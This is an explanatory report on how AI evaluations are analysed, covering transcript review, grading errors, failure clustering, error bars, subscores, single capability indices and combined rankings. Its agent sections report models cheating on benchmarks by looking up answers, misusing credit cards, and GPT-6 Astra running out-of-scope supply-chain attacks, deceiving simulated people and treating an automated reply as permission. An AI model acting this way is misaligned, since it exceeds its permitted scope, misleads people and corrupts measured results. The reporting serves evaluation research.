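Some discoveries don't require statistical analysis. For example, AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* notes that if agents keep running into problems with their tools, evaluators may simply need to fix the test environment.

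The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Sayash Kapoor and colleagues published in 2025, used language models to help read agents' logs from a range of benchmarks. Some agents had searched the web for the benchmark instead of solving the task, and some had misused credit cards while booking flights. In a pass rate, a looked-up answer can count as a success, and a misused card counts as no worse than a badly formatted reply.

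Evaluators now commonly read transcripts to look for cheating, because it can change results substantially. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to over 270 hours depending on how it scored cheating attempts. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had too many runs to review by hand, so it used language models to look for cheating. Neither method can rule out undetected cheating.

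### Wrong answers and missing answers

A response matrix usually records a wrong answer and a missing answer alike as 0. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, separated the two in 2,550 outputs from three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models. The questions came from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions unrelated to the ARC puzzles. With a limit of 2,048 tokens per output, these were the results:

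| Models | Test | Outputs | Hit the limit with no final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | MATH | 450 | 49 (10.9%) |
| DeepSeek | MATH | 300 | 5 (1.7%) |
| Qwen | ARC-Challenge | 450 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | ARC-Challenge | 300 | 0 |

A higher token limit might fix an unfinished answer, but a finished wrong answer needs correcting. When Yang and Hou raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, DeepSeek completed all five answers it had previously left unfinished, of which three were marked right and two wrong. They did not run the Qwen models on MATH with the higher limit, so it is unknown how many of the 49 unfinished outputs would have been right.

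The marking mattered even more. An automatic marker put the DeepSeek models 7.9 percentage points behind the Qwen models on MATH. Yang and Hou then gave suspected marking errors to three language models and counted an answer as right only if all three agreed that it was. This put DeepSeek 6.9 points ahead.

Yang and Hou warn that the judges saw 70 of the 75 DeepSeek outputs marked as failures but only 24 of the 77 from Qwen. Their figures show that this imbalance cannot explain the reversal. Of the 53 Qwen failures the judges did not see, 49 had no final answer, so they could not have been right. Marking the other four as right would reduce DeepSeek's lead by only 0.9 points.

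A better reason for caution is that the judges were language models, which often share errors. They agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.85) and marked all 100 control answers correctly, but the controls were answers that the automatic marker could already decide. No one systematically rechecked the answers that the marker had judged right.

### When an agent does more than its task

An agent can also do something harmful while completing its task, and evaluators who look only at the completion rate will count that run as a success. In September 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra attacked simulated software projects outside the scope of the security test and deceived the simulated people involved. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being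 told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%.

Unclear instructions explain only part of this. After AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. The transcripts also show, as a count of attacks could not, that Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

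The 29.2% reflects both ability and willingness, because a run counts only if the model completes the attack. Astra is a much more capable attacker than the other model, as the results on the simulated company network show. AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often, but reporting both attempts and completions would show how much of the gap comes from skill.

In OpenAI's simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, by contrast, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Both results can be true, since a model may behave better than its predecessor on most tasks but worse in one kind of situation. AISI built its evaluation using information from earlier incidents, while OpenAI's tasks came from ordinary work. In either test, a model may act differently if it suspects a simulation. AISI had also switched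 off the safeguards that normally block this kind of activity, so its figures apply to the model rather than the product that customers use.

Behaviour like this can be rare enough for a short test to miss. During an earlier cyber evaluation that led AISI to declare a security incident, agents took actions beyond the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs. If an agent oversteps in 8% of runs, a five-run test will miss it about two times in three. AISI identified 19 out-of-scope actions in those ten runs, but counting runs gives a better estimate of how often the problem arises, because one decision can lead to several actions within a run.

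### Finding groups that nobody labelled

Someone has to notice a kind of failure in the transcripts before it can be coded, and results can be broken down by a feature only if it has been labelled. Medical imaging researchers met this problem before language models made it widespread. In 2020, the radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described "hidden stratification", in which a good average conceals poor results on an unlabelled subgroup. One example was a program that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many of the patients in the test already had a chest drain, the treatment for the condition, and the program did much better on them than on untreated patients, who are most in need of a diagnosis. The researchers proposed listing important subgroups in advance, examining the errors for patterns, and using software to find clusters.

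EvalTree, which Zhiyuan Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds a tree of skills from the text of the items. A language model describes the skill that each item needs. The program groups items with similar descriptions, splits large groups into smaller ones, and has a language model name each branch. It then lists the branches on which a system does badly as that system's weaknesses. The researchers collected training data aimed at those weaknesses, and it improved a model more than data collected in other ways. The groups are easy to understand, but the method can find only weaknesses that follow the described skills, so it would probably not have separated the bAbI items by whether the answer was "sheep" or "wolf".

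*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) instead groups items by which models fail them. Saban works at Patronus AI, a company that sells evaluation tools. He collected the results of 18 models on 2,664 items from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 items that at least one leading model had failed.

The algorithm begins with a table of passes and failures. Where a model has no result for an item, the program fills in the model's average. It then scales each item's row to a length of 1 and measures the distances between rows. In this invented example, items 1, 2 and 4 are equally hard overall, but item 4 defeats different models:

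| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Distance from item 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Item 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

FailureScope combines these rows with a numerical representation of each item's text, which gets much less weight. It compresses the result to 30 dimensions and looks for dense clusters, leaving out items that don't fit any. A language model then names each cluster based on five typical items. Saban found 25 clusters, most of which contained items from more than one benchmark.

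To check that the clusters had not arisen by chance, Saban shuffled each model's results among the items 1,000 times and measured how well the original clusters held together. They never held together as well as in the real data. This is a weak test, because the algorithm had chosen those clusters to fit the real data. A fairer test would have been to find new clusters in each shuffled table, which Saban avoided because of the computation it required. Shuffling also removes differences in difficulty between items, so even results that reflected only a single ability would probably pass.

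He also built the clusters from 17 models and used them to diagnose the eighteenth, ranking the clusters by how badly it did on them. With 50 items spread over the clusters, the ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the full ranking (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.64 for items spread over the benchmarks and 0.34 for random items. With 100 items, spreading them over the clusters was no better than spreading them over the benchmarks. The comparison also favoured the method, because the groups being ranked were its own clusters. The test therefore shows that a few items can measure how a model does on the clusters, but not that the clusters correspond to skills.

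A second check used the model most similar to a new one to predict which clusters the new model would mostly fail. The AUC was 0.88, but several models had close relatives in the set, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. When one of these was left out, much of its behaviour was still in the data through its relative.

The table itself is a larger worry. Every leading model in the study failed 453 of the 500 items from MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems, and 356 of the 500 from MMLU. It is hard to believe that models from 2026 did so badly, and faulty marking is a likelier explanation. These failures make up 809 of the 1,253 items that Saban clustered, so a cluster that mixes MMLU questions with Python problems could reflect a shared marking fault rather than a shared weakness. Twelve of the models also had no results on three of the benchmarks, which supplied half of the clustered items.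 For those items, two thirds of each row were averages.

### Confirming a group on new items

Even when the table is sound, some groups will score low only by chance. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of solving each item, and a program sorts 1,000 items at random into 25 groups of 40. The worst group will typically score about 56%, but the system will score about 70% on new items of the same kind.

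Evaluators can therefore set some items aside before the search, or write new ones afterwards. They settle on a description of the suspect group, and people who have not seen the system's results choose new items that fit it. The system then attempts these along with other new items that are about as hard for other systems. If it scores 56% on 100 items from the group and 70% on 100 comparison items, a gap of at least that size would arise by chance about 4% of the time. This is much better evidence than the same gap in the original data, because the evaluators chose the group before seeing the new results.

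When evaluators group items by failure patterns, they should leave out the results of the system under test. Otherwise, its failures will help define the groups that are supposed to predict them. Evaluators can run the other models on the new items, assign each item to a group based on those results alone, and only then look at how the system under test performed.

Saban had GPT-5.4 write 1,203 new items aimed at his clusters, which could be used for a test of this kind. If a model failed the original cluster but passed the new items, the cluster might have been an accident, or the name the language model gave it after five examples might have described the wrong skill. Assigning the new items to clusters by other models' results as well as by name would help to distinguish these explanations.

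## When a breakdown misleads and when one number is enough

Every breakdown divides a test into smaller parts, and a score on a small part is less certain than a score on the whole. The standard error of an accuracy score, which is the typical size of its chance error, depends on the accuracy p and the number of items n:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a system that gets 70% right, this is about 1.4 percentage points on 1,000 items and 6.5 points on 50.

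### Error bars for small groups

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates how many questions a test needs to detect a 3-point gap between two language models 80% of the time. If both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, a plausible figure is 969. By the same formula, the smallest gap that 50 questions can detect at that rate is about 13 points. An evaluator whose test is barely large enough to detect a 3-point gap overall will therefore usually miss a gap of that size within a topic.

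Related questions add to the uncertainty. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for the shared passages in real results, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

The usual standard error formula is also unreliable for small groups. If a system gets all 20 items in a group right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the system could never fail on a similar item. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals based on this formula on simulated results. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples. With 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, or a simple Bayesian interval. For 20 right answers out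 of 20, both have a lower bound of about 84%.

Miller's formulas rely on the same theorem, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for tests with thousands of questions. But a breakdown can turn a large test into many small ones. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had around 300 problems in 23 categories when they wrote their paper, and some categories had fewer than three.

### Twenty chances to be wrong

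Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good systems on 20 topics and calls a difference significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

A well-known example of a misleading breakdown comes from medicine. In 1988, a large trial called ISIS-2 showed that aspirin saves lives after a heart attack. When the researchers divided the patients by star sign, aspirin did not seem to help those born under Gemini or Libra.

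Nobody believed the result about star signs, but a chance finding that a model is weak on long legal questions would sound plausible. Ten features with two values each give an analyst 20 groups defined by one feature and 180 defined by two. The analyst also decides where "long" begins and whether a refusal counts as an error. These choices can produce a chance finding without any dishonesty. Someone who notices a gap in the results and tests only that gap has done one calculation, but would have tested a different gap if the results had been different.

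Evaluators have similar freedom in how they run a test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, in which one model scored between 74% and 80% on the same science questions depending on the configuration. On a coding benchmark, changing the software that gives the model its tools changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points. A gap of that size between two models may therefore come entirely from differences in how they were tested.

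The strictest remedy is to write down the groups, the cut-offs and the statistical test before seeing any results. This works for a known concern, such as whether a face classifier does worse on darker-skinned women, but it can't reveal a failure nobody expected. A search for unexpected failures needs either new test items to confirm what it finds or a correction for the number of comparisons.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of 20 comparisons has to meet a threshold of 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%, but detecting a real gap just as reliably then takes nearly twice as many items. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The analyst sorts the p-values (the chance of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference) from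 smallest to largest. The limit is 1/20 of 5% (0.0025) for the smallest, 2/20 of 5% (0.005) for the next, and so on, and the analyst accepts every result up to the last one that meets its limit. If the smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05, the analyst accepts one finding under Bonferroni and four under Benjamini–Hochberg.

When evaluating AI systems, it is often best to use a loose threshold to pick suspicious groups, then a strict one to test those groups on new items. Overlooking a dangerous failure is usually worse than investigating a false alarm, and running a model on more items costs far less than running another medical trial.

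It also helps to check whether the groups differ at all before discussing particular ones. By chance alone, the scores on 20 groups of 50 items would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If the observed standard deviation is 10 points, the real spread between groups, which partial pooling relies on, is about $\sqrt{10^2 - 6.5^2}$, or 7.6 points.

A breakdown can mislead even with only two groups. Suppose system A leads system B by 13 points on law and 5 points on medicine, each with a standard error of 6. Only the lead on law is statistically significant, so an evaluator might report that A is better at law but not at medicine. But the two leads differ by 8 points with a standard error of about 8.5, which is very weak evidence that A's advantage depends on the subject.

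### When a subscore is worth reporting

A subscore is a score on one part of a test, such as its law questions. Testing experts judge subscores partly by their reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test-takers rather than chance. A reliability of 0.9 means that 90% of the variation comes from real differences.

Readers usually want to compare subscores, for instance to learn whether a model is better at mathematics than at law. The difference between two scores is often much less reliable than the scores themselves, because it contains the chance errors of both, while the ability they have in common cancels out. If the two scores vary equally between systems, the reliability of their difference is

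$$r_{\text{diff}} = \frac{\bar r - r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reliability of the two scores and $r_{12}$ is the correlation between them. These are the results for two scores with a reliability of 0.9:

| Correlation between the scores | Reliability of their difference |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0 |

If the models' mathematics and law scores had a correlation of 0.8, half of the variation in the difference between them would be due to chance, even though both scores are very reliable.

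In 2008, the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed another test. A subscore is worth reporting if it predicts a test-taker's true level in that subject better than the total score does. The share of the variation in true levels that the subscore explains is its reliability, $r_s$. The share that the total explains is the total's own reliability, $r_t$, multiplied by the square of $\rho$, the correlation between the true level in the subject and the true level overall. The condition is therefore

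$$r_s > \rho^2\, r_t$$

Suppose a law subscore has a reliability of 0.80 and the total score has a reliability of 0.95. If ρ, the correlation between true law scores and true total scores, is 0.95, the total explains 86% of the variation in true law scores and the law subscore explains 80%. The total is then the better guide to a model's ability in law. If ρ is 0.85, the total explains only 69%, so the law subscore is worth reporting. Haberman also considered a weighted average of the two, which can predict true law scores better than either.

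How reliable a subscore is also depends on which systems are compared. Suppose the chance errors on a subscore have a standard deviation of 6.5 points. In a mix of weak and strong models, true scores might have a standard deviation of 15 points, which gives a reliability of 0.84. Among the leading models, true scores might have a standard deviation of only 5 points, which gives a reliability of 0.37. The subscore separates strong models from weak ones well, but a buyer choosing between the leading models would learn little from it.

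### The case for one number

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a single general factor lay behind their results. Language models show a similar pattern. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) analysed the results of more than 5,000 models on six benchmarks with 28,632 items in total. 858 of these items were enough to reconstruct a model's average score on all six with a typical error of about 0.6 points. A single factor behind the six benchmarks correlated at 0.94 with the total score. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in work on "observational scaling laws", also found that a few dimensions account for most of the differences between models.

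Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned this regularity into a common scale. They gave each model m a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark b a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

This is the two-parameter model from item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of items. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

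A common scale makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Measuring progress over several years requires this, because old models all score zero on benchmarks hard enough for new models, while new models all score close to 100% on those easy enough for old ones. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Subscores could not have shown this trend, because few benchmarks remain useful for long enough.

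The single number also predicts a good deal. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation between models, but it had been fitted to those same scores. METR's time horizons are a better test because they were outside that data. The single number explained 85% of their variation (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison.

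Detailed alternatives have not always done better. BenchMIRT's two dimensions ranked models slightly worse than a plain average, and CogBattery's groups of related tasks barely helped predict scores.

Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* makes a different argument for simple scores, which is that rankings often hold across datasets even when accuracies do not. Image classifiers that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, also tended to do well on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers later built ImageNot, a noisy web dataset that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different from it as they could make it. They trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch and got the same ranking. The accuracies did not carry over between datasets. One well-made test may therefore be enough for someone who only wants to know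 which of two designs is better.

Finally, people have to choose between whole models, because a company can't buy the best parts of each. Anyone who picks a model after reading 40 subscores has implicitly weighted them, and an explicit total at least lets other people see and dispute the weights.

### What a general factor leaves out

A general factor describes how models differ from one another. It does not have to describe what any one of them does badly, as this invented example shows:

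| | Ordinary questions | Questions with irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 70% | 40% |
| Model 3 | 90% | 60% |

The two columns are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variation between the models. Yet every model loses 30 points when a question contains an irrelevant fact. The difference between the columns has a reliability of zero because it is the same for all three models, but it would matter a great deal to anyone using them. Reliability and factor analysis are therefore the wrong tools for deciding whether a weakness exists. With enough matched items, a standard error for the 30-point gap would show whether each model has the weakness.

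The strength of the factor also depends on which models the researchers include. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is its general ability plus a strength specific to that test, and the specific strengths have a standard deviation of 5 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 15 points, the two scores have a correlation of 0.9. If researchers include only leading models, whose general ability has a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation is 0.5, even though the tests and the spread of specific strengths are the same.

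Including many models doesn't remove this problem. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, point out that the Open LLM Leaderboard, the source of the metabench data, consists mostly of adaptations of a few base models. They ran 65 models from 26 organisations on 163 tasks and also found a general factor. But a statistical model that included abilities beyond the general one predicted results on unseen tasks better than a single ability did. Given a new AI model's answers to 16 items, it predicted that AI model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 points. Their main analysis left out reasoning models, so the advantage may differ for the leading models of 2026.

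Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities. Their scale underestimated Claude models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and overestimated several of those models' scores on GeoBench, which uses images. Greg Burnham analyzed much the same data and found a second dimension, strong coding combined with poor vision and mathematics, which he called "Claudiness". A software company and a firm that reads scanned forms could therefore reasonably prefer different models, even if both models had the same index value.

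The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The study's benchmarks probably give extra weight to areas such as mathematics and reasoning. Because the method uses benchmark totals, arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence, even though every answer would stay the same.

Short tests that estimate a total score well are usually bad for finding weaknesses. Metabench has 858 items, an average of 143 per benchmark, which is enough to estimate each benchmark's score but far too few to examine each of the 57 subjects in MMLU.

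### Combining rankings from many tests

Hardt does not claim that the stable rankings of the ImageNet era extend to today's language models. Developers now train on unknown parts of the web, so a weaker model may outscore a stronger one because its training data resembled the test. He suggests training every model on the same practice data before comparing them. In tests that combine many tasks, a stable ranking on each task also doesn't guarantee a stable ranking overall. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers AI benchmarks fundamentally broken but not beyond repair.

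Voting theory explains the problem with combined rankings. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat each measure as a voter that ranks the models. Here are three older models on MMLU's questions about formal logic:

| | Accuracy | Time taken | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% (best) | 0.49 seconds (worst) | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 seconds (best) | 2.00 bytes (worst) |
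| GPT-3.5 | 40% (worst) | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 byte (best) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. These results form a cycle, so a majority vote across the measures produces no winner. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but they searched many combinations of models and measures, so this does not mean that most comparisons produce a cycle.

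Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but adding a model can then reverse the order of two others. On questions about world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already ranked. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. GPT-3.5 then moved ahead overall, although neither model's results had changed. Adding a model caused reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

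The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no rule for combining rankings can avoid all such problems. With three or more options and at least two voters, no rule can always meet these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking from any set of votes.
- It ranks A above B if every voter does.
- It doesn't let one voter decide everything.
- It ranks A and B using only how the voters rank those two.

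Guanhua Zhang and Hardt applied the theorem to AI benchmarks in 2024 and described a trade-off. The more model rankings differ between a benchmark's tasks, the more its overall ranking depends on irrelevant changes, such as adding a weak model.

The theorem does not apply to plain averages of accuracy, because they use the size of each lead as well as its direction. Whether A ranks above B then depends only on their own scores. But an average makes sense only if a point on one test is worth a point on another, and there is no obvious way to average accuracy with a time in seconds. If evaluators rescale each test so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100, a new weak model can change the scale and reverse the order of two others.

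Averages are also easier to inflate than rankings in one respect. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses developers who train a model on a benchmark's own data. If this adds 40 points to the model's score on one test out of ten, its average rises by 4 points. If models are compared only by their rank on each test, the most it can gain is first place on that test. But rankings don't show how certain each lead is. In an invented example from Miller, a model loses two tests out of three, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and wins the third by 2.5, though only the win is statistically significant.

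Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of votes, but real measures often agree enough to avoid the worst cases. Majority voting is safe, for example, if the models can be arranged in a line so that, under each measure, they rank lower the further they are on either side of the top model. Gordienko and colleagues examined 3,486 combinations of models and measures on the MMLU data, and this condition held for every subject in 1,426 of them. If all the measures rank the models identically, every sensible rule gives the same result. A combined ranking is therefore most trustworthy when the measures largely agree.

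Even a single kind of test can fail to separate the top models. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, removing two of 57,477 user ratings changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The researchers had searched for the most influential ratings, so removing ratings at random would affect the ranking much less. The top two models were also almost tied, so a user would have lost little by choosing either. Publishing uncertainty intervals and declaring ties would solve most of this problem without breaking down the scores.

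In other cases, the tasks behind the total need better scoring. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that agents ranked next to each other in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differed by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests. On ALE-Bench, contest scores separated the top ten agents, but all ten tied when Hu scored each run only on whether it beat the median human. Giving partial credit for how well each run did restores the differences and still produces one number.

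### Which decision needs which summary

A single index is the best available way to follow progress over several years or to compare models that took different tests. Its users should occasionally check that the trend holds with different benchmarks. A total score with an uncertainty interval is also enough to make a shortlist, provided that models that aren't clearly different are treated as tied.

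To choose a model for a particular job, a buyer needs a breakdown first and then a single number. The buyer multiplies the error rate on each kind of task by how common that kind is and by what an error costs, then adds up the results. In the first section, system A solved 95% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, while system B solved 85% and 60%. A was more accurate overall for a firm whose work was 90% easy items. But if an error costs $1 on an easy item and $20 on a hard one, A's errors cost $144.50 per 100 items and B's cost $93.50, so the firm should choose B.

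A developer trying to improve a model needs the breakdown and can tolerate some false leads because checking them takes little effort. Researchers who claim that a model relies on a shortcut need test items for which the shortcut and rival rules give different answers, regardless of the model's overall accuracy.

Safety decisions should not depend on an average if good results on common requests can offset serious failures on rare ones. The relevant figure is the highest plausible failure rate in each group of requests where a failure would do great harm. If a model safely handles all 50 test requests in such a group, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, however many items the rest of the test contains.
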